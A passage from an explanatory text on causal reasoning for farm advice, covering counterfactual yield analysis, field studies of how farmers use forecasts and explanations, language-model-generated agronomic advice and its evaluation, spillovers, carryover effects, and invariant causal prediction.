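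Suppose the grower instead compares the field with a neighbour's, which yielded 4.5 t/ha in the same drought with 150 kg of nitrogen and a remainder of zero. Half of the 1.0 t/ha gap comes from nitrogen and half from the remainder. Drought is the right answer for the first comparison, but it explains none of this gap because both fields had it. It therefore helps an agronomist to ask what the grower expected before looking for causes.

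It also matters which causes the grower can do something about. Nobody can prevent a drought, but irrigation can reduce its effect on the crop, much as Karimi and colleagues suggest a climate-controlled greenhouse to cancel the effect of altitude on temperature. The nitrogen rate is easier to change, though even there the diagnosis of one season can be a bad guide to the next. Suppose fertilizer is so expensive that the extra 50 kg costs as much as 0.75 t of grain. It would have lost the grower 0.25 t/ha in this year's drought, but it would gain 0.25 in a normal year. The grower has to decide before knowing the weather. If the chance of drought is $q$, the expected gain in t/ha is

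$$(1-q) \times 1.0 + q \times 0.5 - 0.75 = 0.25 - 0.5\,q,$$

which is positive whenever droughts come less than every other year. With a drought one year in five, the grower should apply the extra nitrogen next spring, although it would have been a mistake this time.

No one can check directly that the field would have yielded 4.0 t/ha with more nitrogen, because it received only 100 kg that season. König and colleagues note that true counterfactuals are available only in simulations. A crop simulation model can provide one, but its reliability depends on how closely the model matches the field. The closest real check is a strip of the same field that got 150 kg in the same year. The strip would have had the same drought and nearly the same soil and pests, so a yield close to 4.0 t/ha would support the equation. An irrigated strip could likewise test the equation's estimate of the drought's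 effect. The grower has to set up both strips before there is any failure to explain.

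## How farmers and advisers use forecasts, reasons and effect estimates

A test strip gives growers evidence from their own land. Most advice comes from elsewhere, as an instruction, a forecast, an estimate of the gain from an action, or a reason why the action works. Causal models can supply the estimates and reasons, but these help only if they change what farmers do.

Studies of how farmers and advisers use forecasts, reasons and effect estimates measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Researchers can use surveys to ask people which explanations they prefer and how far they would trust a system. In field experiments, they can observe whether people change their decisions, and some also measure profit. A farmer may like and trust an explanation but still make the same decisions as the year before.

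### Seaweed farmers who had not noticed pod size

Seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida, Indonesia, cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water and harvest them about five weeks later. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) surveyed 489 of these farmers, who had 18 years of experience on average. Nearly all of them knew how far apart they set their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size.

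The team randomly chose 117 farmers for trials on their own plots. For 65 of them, the team sorted the pods the farmers had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each size on its own lines. For the other 52, it planted pods of set weights at random positions and also compared spacings of 15 and 20 cm. The farmers helped plant and weigh the pods, and saw all the raw data.

Pod size mattered a great deal. Switching from a farmer's average size to the best one would raise income by a predicted median of 7% in the sorted trials and 38% in the trials with set weights. Changing the spacing offered little gain because most farmers already used about 15 cm, the better distance on 80% of the plots. Most farmers who ignored earlier assistance programmes' advice to use wider spacing were therefore right to do so.

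Taking part in a trial had no detectable effect on the pod sizes farmers used afterwards. Staff then gave each farmer a table of the returns from each size on that farmer's plot, pointed out the best size and talked through the results. About two months later, the average pod size used by trial farmers had increased by 7 g relative to a control group, whose pods averaged 95 g. That estimate is borderline significant, with a standard error of 4.1 g, but the difference between the effects before and after farmers received the table is clearer (p = 0.003).

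The average change in pod size is a poor measure of whether farmers followed the results, because the best size differed between plots. About 55% of the farmers in the set-weight trials learned that they should use larger pods. If they had all increased their pod size by 20 g and the rest had reduced theirs by 20 g, the average would have risen by only 2 g. The estimate for this group was 2.2 g, which is equally consistent with full compliance and with almost none. A better measure would have been the difference between each farmer's pod size and the best size for that plot.

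The table showed farmers an effect estimate from an experiment, but didn't explain why one size grew better. It also identified the best size, and no group received that recommendation without the supporting figures, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the figures from that of the recommendation. Before the trials, only about 10% of farmers said they would change their methods on the advice of a friend, an aid organisation or the government, while about 40% said they would change them because of results from other plots. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that a recommendation alone would have had less influence.

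Hanna and colleagues did not measure income after the farmers changed their pods. Their predictions assume that seaweed prices would stay the same even if everyone grew more. Choosing the best size after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate its advantage, as it did with the fertilizer rates in the Japanese wheat trial.

### Teaching the ecology of pests

Unlike the seaweed table, farmer field schools teach the mechanism. They began among Indonesian rice farmers in the late 1980s, after heavy insecticide use had killed the spiders and other predators that controlled the brown planthopper, a rice pest. A group of farmers meets regularly in a field throughout the season, counts pests and their natural enemies, and discusses whether to spray. Some groups put a spider in a cage with planthoppers to see how many it eats.

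Causal knowledge can help farmers with decisions that no fixed instruction covers. For example, a farmer told to spray at ten planthoppers per plant will spray even if the field is full of spiders. If the farmer knows that spiders eat planthoppers and that the spray kills both, they may decide to wait.

A field school also provides practice, regular contact with a trainer and the company of neighbours trying the same thing, so comparing its graduates with other farmers can, at best, show the effect of the whole course. To isolate the value of reasons, researchers could randomly assign farmers to receive an instruction alone, the same instruction with its estimated gain, or both with an explanation of the mechanism. They would then need to follow all three groups into a season with unfamiliar conditions, when understanding the mechanism should help most.

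### Monsoon forecasts without explanations

Farmers can also act on information that contains no causal explanation. In Telangana, India, they have to decide how much land to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, estimate that when the rains come three weeks late, farmers lose 6.9 to 11.5% of their cotton yield and 2.7 to 4.5% of their rice yield. Some farmers expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others.

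In 2022, researchers ran a randomized trial in 250 Indian villages. They offered a forecast in 100 villages and insurance in 50, and left the other 100 as a control group. The forecast, issued about 40 days ahead, predicted that the monsoon would start between 11 and 19 June, followed by a dry spell and then continuous rain after 29 June. The message appears in *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. It did not explain how the forecast worked or say what to plant.

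Farmers offered the forecast ended up with expectations 26% closer to the true onset date than those of the control group. Their responses depended on what they had expected before:

| Earlier expectation | Land cultivated | Farm investment (standard deviations) | Farm profit, without flood-hit farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | −22% | −0.08 | −$341 |
| Close to the forecast | no change | no change | no change |
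| Late monsoon | +21% | +0.31 | +$493 |

Since the three groups are about equal in size, the average change in land is close to zero. Anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast. The difference in investment between the early and late groups is significant (p < 0.001), although the reduction in the early group is not significant by itself.

The forecast needed no explanation because planting is largely a matter of responding to the monsoon, which sowing a field doesn't affect. Farmers already knew that a late start hurts cotton and lacked only the date. The seaweed farmers, by contrast, could choose the size of their pods but did not know that it mattered. No village in Telangana received an explanation with the forecast, so the trial doesn't show whether one would have persuaded more people.

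The effect on profit is much less certain than the effect on planting. The profit estimates in the table are imprecise and leave out farmers affected by floods, which damaged many farms in early July. Leaving them out could bias the comparison if farmers who had planted more were also more likely to report damage.

Profit fell among farmers who had expected an early monsoon, which casts doubt on the claim that the forecast helped everyone. Profits from their off-farm businesses rose by an estimated $80 in the full sample, which is less than the $341 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. They may have gained in other ways, such as by borrowing less or taking less risk. Food consumption per person rose by 7% (p = 0.040) among all farmers offered the forecast, but Burlig and colleagues pooled the groups for this estimate, so it doesn't show whether those who cut back were better off.

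The forecast was also right that year. J-PAL reports that it was right about 73% of the time in tests against fifty earlier years. A farmer who expands in response to a wrong forecast could lose money, so the long-run gain is smaller than the gain in a year when the forecast is right. *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2019) found that investment, migration and rural wages responded to official monsoon forecasts in the parts of India where those forecasts were accurate.

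### Scaling up with AI

India has since sent similar messages to far more people. In May and June 2025, the agriculture ministry texted forecasts made with AI to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, two to four weeks before the rains. *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, by the digital farm advice non-profit Precision Development (PxD), describes the programme. India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, 2026). In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced $60 million to help bring weather and crop disease forecasts to 100 million farmers in Asia and East Africa within three years (*AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026).

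Most of the figures on how farmers used these forecasts come from surveys. PxD's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that 90% of farmers surveyed after a 2024 round, which reached 9.45 million farmers, found the information useful for planting decisions. Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) reports that 31–52% of farmers surveyed in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar after the 2025 round adjusted their planting. The second figure is weak evidence of the forecast's effect because there was no comparison group, and many farmers adjust their planting when the rains come early or late even without a forecast. Government call centre staff also asked the questions, which may have influenced the answers.

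PxD also randomized part of the 2025 programme in the state of Odisha. Farmers in 57 administrative blocks received both voice calls and text messages, and those in 61 blocks received only texts. Comparing the two groups can show the effect of adding calls to texts, but not the effect of the forecast itself, because both groups were sent one.

Some promotional claims about forecasts go well beyond the evidence. The University of Chicago, whose researchers worked on the AI forecasts, claimed in an article that early forecasts "nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes". If this refers to the Telangana trial, it is hard to reconcile with a 7% rise in food consumption and no clear overall gain in farm profit.

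In mid-May 2026, the weather service predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, five days early, but it came late, according to *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026). Even a correct date for Kerala would be little help in Telangana, because the onset in Kerala is largely uncorrelated with the onset in the rest of India, according to research cited by Burlig and colleagues.

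### What dairy farmers want explained

Developers often ask users what explanations they want, and two surveys asked German dairy farmers this using invented examples. Girmay and Möhrle (2025), in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, used a hypothetical system that warns of mastitis, an udder infection, and explains a warning with a short text, a set of rules, a comparison with the rest of the herd, or a chart of the cow's measurements over time.

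The 14 farmers in that survey had no clear favourite format. They rated the rules easiest to understand, with a median of 5 out of 5, but the rules and the text had the same median trust rating of 4. Many preferred the chart for deciding on treatment, and several wanted to switch between formats. Thirteen people from software companies then guessed what farmers would like. Six chose the rules and only three chose the chart, which the group also thought farmers would find hardest to understand. The samples are small, but the results suggest that developers should not rely on their own guesses about what farmers prefer.

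Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, asked 40 dairy farmers how much detail they wanted about feeding, breeding and animal health. Some wanted to know every factor behind a recommendation, while others wanted only an alert. Farmers who used digital systems more often tended to want more technical detail about feeding (a correlation of 0.42), and older farmers tended to want less (−0.34). One group, typically older and experienced, wanted explanations about breeding or health but none about feeding, which they felt they already knew.

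Individual correlations from this survey are weak evidence. The team compared eight characteristics of the farmers with six preferences, which makes 48 tests. Seven of these were significant, but about two or three would be significant by chance even if nothing were related.

Both surveys measured stated preferences or trust, and neither observed how farmers treated their cows. They also concern explanations of an assessment, which can show why the system flagged possible mastitis but not how much an antibiotic would help. Preferences are an especially poor guide to what farmers have overlooked. The dairy farmer who wants no explanation about feeding may be right, or may have missed something for years. The seaweed farmers would hardly have asked for a chart of pod size, because they had not noticed that it mattered.

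### A language model rewrites its rice advice

Language models can turn charts and tables into plain-language advice. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (2025), using yields from 28 rice fields on one farm in Fukushima, Japan. They trained a random forest on 66 observations from three years to predict yield from 37 soil, weather and management inputs. They then gave a chart of the model's SHAP scores to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.

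The model first wrote advice from the chart alone. In each of ten further rounds, it wrote code for more analyses and rewrote the advice using the results. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models then scored all 11 versions, with the round numbers hidden, from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including clarity, practicality and scientific credibility.

| Judges | First version (round 0) | Best version | Last version (round 10) |
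|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The early rewrites replaced vague suggestions with specific ones. Later versions grew longer and more abstract, and the scientists rated the last one well below the first. The language models judging the advice scored it too high on every criterion, by 1.4 to 2.3 points. As a group, they ranked the rounds in roughly the same order as the scientists did, but Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, was the worst at identifying the best round.

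The scientists' ratings for how well the advice considered costs rose from the early rounds to a peak in rounds 7 and 8. The dataset contained no prices or costs, so these experts were giving credit for economics that the language model had supplied itself.

The best-rated version also tells farmers to "ensure" that daily maximum temperatures stay above 25°C for the first 40 days after transplanting, which is impossible in an open paddy. It recommends water 3–5 cm deep during cool periods. That may be sound general agronomy, but it isn't a finding from this farm, because the dataset contains no measurements of water depth.

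### How a fluent reason hides a missing cause

SHAP scores describe a model's predictions, so a language model that turns them into advice has to add a causal claim. Suppose a SHAP chart shows higher predicted yields in fields that were warmer early in the season. The text might call warmth "associated with" yield, then call it a "driver", then tell the farmer to warm the water, with each sentence seeming to follow from the last. But the warmer fields may also have had a different variety or planting date, and with only three seasons of data, a warm year could have differed from the others in many ways.

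The language model can make the claim more convincing by adding a true statement about plants. In the two-soil district, a model without soil data gave extra nitrogen a score of −0.25 t/ha. A language model could explain that too much nitrogen makes wheat grow tall and fall over, and advise farmers to cut back. Too much nitrogen can do that, but farmers who took the advice would lose an average of 1.0 t/ha. If the score had been positive, the language model could just as easily have explained that nitrogen builds a larger canopy. Because a plausible reason is available for either sign, having one is not evidence that the effect is real.

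The crop scientists could recognise advice that contradicted general agronomy, but they could not tell from the text whether warmth or nitrogen had the claimed effect on this particular farm. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured expert opinion of the advice's quality. They did not test the advice with farmers or in the field, so their study does not show how it affects decisions or profit.

A safer system would give the language model an effect estimate, its range and a description of the comparison behind it, and limit the model to restating them in plain words. The estimate could still be confounded, but the wording would not add a new causal claim.

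### Pest advice checked by officers in Ghana

Human review can catch some of these errors. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system for pest advice in Ghana. The system looks up approved pesticides in a database and sends its drafts for review to extension officers, the advisers who normally visit farms. The 30 officers surveyed supported an average of about 1,480 farmers each, so drafts that need little editing could save them a lot of time.

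Officers reviewed 135 reports during training sessions and accepted 116 of them (86%) without changing their substance. Of the 19 they corrected, 16 needed changes to the choice or dose of pesticide, such as the name of a product or the amount to put in a knapsack sprayer. In the questionnaire, however, officers reported noticing mistakes or mismatches with local pesticide guidelines in nearly half of cases, so the acceptance rate may overstate how often the advice was right. The rate also doesn't show whether the treatment controlled the pest or was worth its cost.

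The system saves time by reusing advice that an officer has already approved. It does this only when the crop, pest and growth stage are the same and a combined score reaches 0.83. The score gives a weight of 0.6 to location and 0.4 to how similarly the damage is described. If a perfect match on location scores 1, the damage descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575. This could be a problem for spraying, because the benefit depends on how bad the infestation is, and a farmer with a lightly infested field may waste money by following advice that was right for a neighbour's heavily infested one.

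Li and colleagues also surveyed 36 farmers who had used the system at training and demonstration workshops. The farmers strongly agreed that an officer's approval increased their trust, and most estimated that the system had saved most of their crop. The survey is good evidence of stated trust, but estimating the crop saved requires knowing how much damage the pest would have done without the advice, which a farmer with no untreated plot can't observe. The same problem affects broader claims, such as the World Bank's statement in *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) that digital tools are helping to improve farm productivity.

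### Advice that farmers can afford and carry out

Farmers may understand and believe an estimate but be unable to use it. Burlig and colleagues note that a lack of land, labour or credit could stop farmers from acting on a forecast. In Telangana, however, farmers who received good news were able to plant 21% more land. Knowing that a dry spell is coming is also less useful to farmers who can't irrigate. In 2026, limited irrigation and weak local advice made it harder for smallholders in rain-fed areas to cope with the delayed monsoon, according to Saha and colleagues.

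Some obstacles to using advice are practical. Officers and farmers in Ghana named poor mobile coverage as the main difficulty, and both asked for messages in Twi, a local language. The brand names that officers added to the pesticide advice made it possible for farmers to buy the product. In the Japanese study, the best-rated advice suggested windbreaks or temporary covers in cold weather, without any data on their cost.

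Even a profitable practice can be a bad choice for a farmer with no savings. In the earlier drought example, the extra nitrogen was profitable on average if drought came every fifth year, but it lost the grower 0.25 t/ha in the drought year. A farmer who borrows to buy the fertilizer could still owe money after a drought, and may reasonably decide against the extra nitrogen. An adviser who reports only the average profit leaves out the drought-year loss, which this farmer needs to know about.

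### What an adviser could pass on

An adviser who had estimated the effect of the extra nitrogen could say:

> On fields like yours, another 50 kg of nitrogen per hectare should add about a tonne of wheat in a normal year, probably between 0.6 and 1.4 tonnes. In a drought, it should add about half a tonne. It would take 0.75 tonnes of extra wheat to pay for the fertilizer. Our figures come from clay soils, so they may not hold on sand. We suggest trying it on a few strips first.

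The farmer can compare the gain with the cost, see that the range includes a loss, and judge whether their field resembles those in the study. Farmers who want less detail could get just the gain and the cost, with the rest available on request. A mechanism is worth adding if it helps with a decision the figures don't cover. For example, a farmer who knows that dry soil limits nitrogen uptake might wait for rain before buying more nitrogen.

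The farmer should lay out the strips in neighbouring pairs and toss a coin to decide which strip in each pair gets the extra nitrogen. Suppose the differences between paired strips have a standard deviation of 0.4 t/ha. A single pair would leave an uncertainty of about 0.8 t/ha either way, which is too much to be useful. Eight pairs would reduce it to about 0.33 t/ha. If the measured gain were 1.0 t/ha, the range would be about 0.67 to 1.33 t/ha, which still includes the break-even point of 0.75 t/ha.

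If the adviser's estimate applies to this field, the farmer can combine it with the strip results, giving more weight to the more precise source. The combined range is about 0.77 to 1.23 t/ha, just above break-even.

The conditions in the message also help the farmer interpret the result. If the trial year is dry and the strips gain only half a tonne, the farmer will have lost money on the nitrogen, but the result will match what the adviser predicted for a drought. A farmer who had been told only to expect a tonne would probably decide the advice was wrong.

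## Neighbouring fields, later seasons and new regions

An estimate from clay soils may not hold on sand. Conditions other than soil type can also differ between the fields in a study and the field where someone uses the result. The neighbours may spray less, the season may be wetter, the soil may still hold last year's fertilizer, or grain may be cheaper because many farmers followed the same advice.

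### When the neighbours' choices matter

Giving each field just two potential yields, one with the treatment and one without, assumes that treating other fields doesn't affect its yield. A spillover is an effect of one field's treatment on another. Spillovers can occur because moths fly between crops, spray drifts on the wind, and farms along a canal share water.

Let $t$ be 1 if a cotton field's owner sprays and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be the share of neighbouring fields that get sprayed. Suppose the bollworm costs the field

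$$L = 600 - 300\,t - 200\,s$$

kilograms per hectare. A trial sprays every other field, so $s$ is 0.5 everywhere. Sprayed fields lose 200 kg/ha and the others lose 500. The difference of 300 is what one farmer gains by spraying while the neighbours carry on as before. But spraying the whole district rather than none of it would save 500 kg/ha, because no field would be left to breed moths for the others.

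Now suppose the insecticide drives moths into neighbouring fields, so that the last term is $+200\,s$. The trial again shows a difference of 300 kg/ha, but spraying the whole district would save only 100 kg/ha. A ministry planning a spraying campaign could not use this trial to distinguish the two cases.

An area-wide trial, which assigns whole districts to spray or not, would find 500 kg/ha in the first case and 100 in the second, provided the districts are far enough apart that few moths cross between them. The sample is much smaller, however, since 20 districts of 100 fields can be closer to 20 observations than to 2,000. Researchers can also randomize twice, first to decide whether each district sprays 25% or 75% of its fields, then to pick the fields. In the first case, unsprayed fields would lose 550 kg/ha in the lightly sprayed districts and 450 in the others, which reveals the spillover.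 Comparing sprayed and unsprayed fields within each district would still give 300.

Buffers are enough when the spillover travels only a short way. If strips are 30 metres wide and drift protects the nearest 10 metres of each unsprayed strip, a third of the control area has in effect been treated, and the yield that spraying appears to save drops from 300 to 200 kg/ha. Leaving those 10 metres out of the harvest data fixes this, but it would not help with moths that fly for kilometres. Tsoumas and colleagues note that the Greek bollworm traps stand far enough apart not to interfere with one another. A spray on one plot could still reduce the number of moths reaching the next, and their equation for the effect of spraying has no term for sprays on nearby plots.

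When farms share water, a trial can overstate the benefit of irrigation. If ten farms at the head of a canal take extra water and the farms below them serve as controls, the controls get less than usual, and the measured gain includes their loss. It may also be impossible to extend the gain to every farm. Suppose extra irrigation adds 0.5 t/ha, but the canal can supply it to only 40 of its 100 farms. A programme for all 100 would then add about 0.2 t/ha on average.

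### What one season leaves for the next

Suppose a wheat grower tests an extra 50 kg of nitrogen on strips, as in the adviser's example, and repeats the trial the next year. The extra nitrogen raises yield by 1.0 t/ha in a normal year and has to raise it by 0.75 t/ha to pay for itself. Suppose the soil also keeps enough of the nitrogen to add 0.3 t/ha the year after.

If the grower swaps the strips, last year's fertilized strips become the controls and yield an extra 0.3 t/ha from leftover nitrogen. The measured gain is then 0.7 t/ha, and the nitrogen appears unprofitable. If the strips stay where they are, the measured gain is 1.3 t/ha. Assigning the strips at random each year spreads the leftover nitrogen evenly on average and gives a measured gain of 1.0 t/ha, but this omits the 0.3 t/ha that the nitrogen adds the following year. The grower needs a record of both years' doses to work out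 the full return.

Pest resistance builds up over several treatments, so a short trial can miss it. If 10 of 1,000 insects are resistant to a spray that kills 95% of the rest, the first treatment kills 94% of the population. A trial of that treatment would measure this correctly, but 17% of the survivors are resistant. If their offspring inherit resistance unchanged and numbers recover to 1,000 after each treatment, the second spray kills 79% and the third only 19%. Real insects mate, and resistance often spreads more slowly, especially where unsprayed fields nearby supply susceptible partners.

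Farmers also respond to the weeds that remain after earlier treatments. Suppose herbicide this year leaves 20% of fields weedy next year, compared with 60% without it, and a weedy field loses 1.0 t/ha if unsprayed next year and 0.2 t/ha if sprayed. With no spraying next year, this year's herbicide would save an average of 0.4 t/ha of next year's crop. Comparing fields that are equally weedy next year would hide this benefit, because weeds are the mediator through which this year's herbicide affects next year's yield. Ignoring the weeds can also mislead, because they both prompt farmers to spray next year and reduce yield, which makes them a confounder when estimating the effect of next year's spraying.

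The way out is to treat the two years in order. Write $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the two sprays and $w$ for the weeds in between. If the farmer's second decision depends only on the weeds and the first spray,

$$\mathsf{E}[Y \mid do(t_1, t_2)] = \sum_w \mathsf{E}[Y \mid t_1, t_2, w]\,P(w \mid t_1).$$

The formula averages over the weeds that the first spray would leave, instead of holding them fixed. It works only if some weedy fields went unsprayed. The answer also depends on how the farmer would respond to the weeds. If every farmer sprayed every weedy field, this year's herbicide would save only 0.08 t/ha of yield next year, and most of its benefit would come from having 40 fewer fields in every 100 to spray.

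### A nitrogen rate for an unknown season

The economically optimal nitrogen rate on the same field changes from year to year, and nobody knows it until the season is over. The hypothetical wheat field that yielded $4000 + 25x - 0.08x^2$ kg/ha had its optimum at 125 kg of nitrogen, when a kilogram of nitrogen cost as much as 5 kg of grain. Suppose that was a normal season, and that the coefficient 25 falls to 17 in a dry season and rises to 33 in a wet one. The optimum then drops to 75 kg in the dry season and rises to 175 kg in the wet one.

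| Season | Chance | Best rate in hindsight (kg/ha) | Loss from applying 75 kg | Loss from applying 125 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1/4 | 75 | 0 | 200 |
| Normal | 1/2 | 125 | 200 | 0 |
| Wet | 1/4 | 175 | 800 | 200 |
| Average | | | 300 | 100 |

Even an excellent trial in a dry year would recommend 75 kg, and a grower who followed it every year would lose 200 kg more grain per hectare each year than one who applied 125 kg. Adding plots to that trial would not help, because they would all have the same weather, as the 970 cells in the Japanese wheat trial did.

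With $f_W$ for the yield curve in weather $W$, the best rate to choose in advance satisfies

$$p\,\mathsf{E}\left[f_W'(x)\right] = w,$$

where $p$ and $w$ are again the prices of grain and nitrogen. It happens to equal the average of the hindsight rates here because the three curves bend equally. In general it doesn't. Suppose each kilogram of nitrogen adds 12 kg of grain, but only up to 60 kg in a dry year and 180 kg in a wet one. If wet years come half the time, each kilogram between those limits adds 6 kg of grain on average and costs 5, so the grower should apply 180. If they come two years in five, it adds 4.8, and the grower should stop at 60. The average of the two hindsight rates, 120, is not the best choice in either case.

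The best fixed rate in the table, 125, loses 100 kg/ha a year compared with perfect foresight, so a seasonal forecast could recover at most that much on this field. Splitting the dose can recover some of it. A grower can apply 75 kg early, wait to see how wet the spring is, and add the rest only if it is likely to be worthwhile.

### When every farm adopts the practice

A trial on a few farms does not affect the grain price. Suppose a new practice raises yield from 5.0 to 5.5 t/ha and costs $60 per hectare, with grain at $200 a tonne. The first farmer to adopt it earns an extra $40 per hectare. If everyone adopts it and the larger harvest pushes the price down to $190, each farm earns $985 per hectare after paying for the practice, $15 less than before anyone adopted it.

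Still, no farmer would gain by dropping the practice, because a farm without it would earn $950 at the new price. A comparison of adopters with the remaining non-adopters would still show a benefit of $35 per hectare, which would be correct for a farmer deciding alone. But it would miss the $50 that both groups had lost, while grain buyers gained from the lower price. The risk of missing such a loss is greatest for a perishable crop with a local market, whereas one district's wheat hardly affects the world price. The predicted incomes of the seaweed farmers in Indonesia assumed unchanged prices, so they would be less reliable if all the farmers sold to the same few traders.

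### Taking an effect to a new region

To carry an effect to another region, an analyst averages the field-specific effects over the fields found there:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \sum_x \tau(x)\,P_{\text{new}}(x).$$

Extra nitrogen added 0.5 t/ha on good soil and 1.5 t/ha on poor soil in the two-soil district, for an average of 1.0 t/ha. In a region where 80% of fields have good soil, it would add 0.7 t/ha on average. If the dose costs as much as 0.8 t of grain per hectare, advice to apply it to every field is profitable in the district but loses money in the region.

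The formula works only if the same mechanism operates in both regions, so that fields with equal measurements respond equally. If phosphorus limits the wheat in the new region, more nitrogen may not raise yields on either soil. The analyst also needs data from both regions on whatever modifies the effect, and every kind of field in the new region must have a counterpart in the old one. When a lottery decides which fields are treated, the analyst can estimate the average effect in the original region without recording the soil, but still needs soil records to apply the result elsewhere. In Ghana, an adviser who applied the median gain from the Sudan Savannah maize trials to the zone between forest and savannah would overstate the gain there about threefold.

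Predictive models also have trouble in new places, but they are easier to test because a forecast can be compared with a harvest. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data* (2025) reports that one large neural network for predicting American crop yields did well in the four states it was first built for but failed beyond them. Another model that needed less than a hundredth of the computing resources transferred better. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) tests models on each of five African countries after training them on the other four, and reports that they consistently do substantially worse in a new country unless they are adapted to it.

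Weed detectors, which find weeds in photographs, can score much lower on images from new datasets. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports a mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.603 on new images from the training dataset and 0.148 on other datasets. Some of that gap comes from differences in how people labelled the weeds. *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (2026) found that a good score on images from the training dataset did not predict how far the score would fall elsewhere. If a study uses such a detector to measure its outcome, these errors will carry over into its effect estimate.

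### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Data from several places might show which relations still hold in a new place and which don't. Jonas Peters and two colleagues built on this idea in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), which sets out a method called invariant causal prediction (ICP). ICP uses data from several environments, such as regions or years, and assumes that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in all of them, even if the causes themselves vary. For every possible set of inputs, it fits a model and tests whether the errors look alike in each environment. It discards the sets that fail and reports the inputs common to all the sets that remain.

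As a small example, the table gives mean yields in t/ha for the two-soil district and its neighbour, where farmers spread nitrogen without regard to soil.

| Inputs in the set | First district | Neighbouring district | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.15 | 7.0 | No |
| Nitrogen | 6.9 with, 7.4 without | 7.5 with, 6.5 without | No |
| Soil | 8.1 good, 6.2 poor | 8.25 good, 5.75 poor | No |
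| Soil and nitrogen | 8.5 and 8.0 good, 6.5 and 5.0 poor | 8.5 and 8.0 good, 6.5 and 5.0 poor | Yes |

Only the set with both soil and nitrogen passes, so ICP returns both as causes. Without soil data, every set would fail and ICP would return no causes, which is much better than a confident claim that nitrogen lowers yield.

The method depends on the environments differing in useful ways. If farmers in both districts had followed the same habits, all four sets would have passed, and no input appears in all four. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) points out that ICP tests invariance only across the environments in the data, so a relation may hold in every region studied and fail in a new one. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) worked out the most that invariance can establish. Given suitable environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain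 all the direct causes and no effects of the outcome. Many sets can qualify, and the smallest is the set of direct causes.

ICP also requires that the environment has no direct effect on the outcome, a condition that *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) includes in its definition of an environment. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) recommends using regions and time periods as environments in the physical sciences. These choices are riskier on farms, because two regions nearly always differ in some pest, soil property or farming habit that nobody recorded. Tsoumas and colleagues propose using climate zones or host crops as environments for forecasting the bollworm. Host crops look like a poor choice, since a field of a different crop could hold more or fewer moths in identical weather.

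### Potatoes in Cyprus

In *Invariant learning as a pathway to robust potato yield prediction*, Neophytides, Tsoumas and colleagues applied ICP to 809 potato parcels in Cyprus, 466 near the coast and 343 inland. They tested 12 satellite and 9 weather measurements in separate runs, and concluded that all 21 could be considered causes of yield.

The reported p-values may mean the opposite of what the study concludes. ICP keeps a set of predictors when the test *fails* to find a difference between environments, so a small p-value counts against the set. The study's formula follows this rule, but its text describes accepting sets with p-values below the threshold, and it gives p-values of about 0.003 for the satellite set and 0.004 for the weather set. If these p-values come from the test for equal errors, neither set is invariant and the method found no causes.

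Invariance might fail here for two reasons. Neophytides and colleagues mention sea spray and salty soil near the coast, which could affect potatoes directly and are not among the inputs. The yields also include one of 22.1 tonnes per decare (221 t/ha), more than ten times the mean, and a few records like that could make the errors more spread out in one region than in the other. The study does not test whether the chosen inputs improve forecasts, leaving that for later work.

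### Invariant risk minimization and its rivals

ICP needs a list of meaningful inputs, which a photograph of a field doesn't provide. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed a method, IRM, that learns its own inputs. A function $\Phi$ turns the raw data into features, and a predictor $v$ turns the features into a forecast. With $R^e$ for the expected error in environment $e$, IRM looks for

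$$\min_{\Phi,\,v} \sum_e R^e(v \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \in \arg\min_{v'} R^e(v' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The condition is that a separate predictor for any one environment would do no better than the shared one. Suppose weeds grow mostly on dark soil in one set of photographs and on pale soil in another. A detector that relied on soil colour would need a different rule for each set, so IRM should lead it to rely on leaf shape instead.

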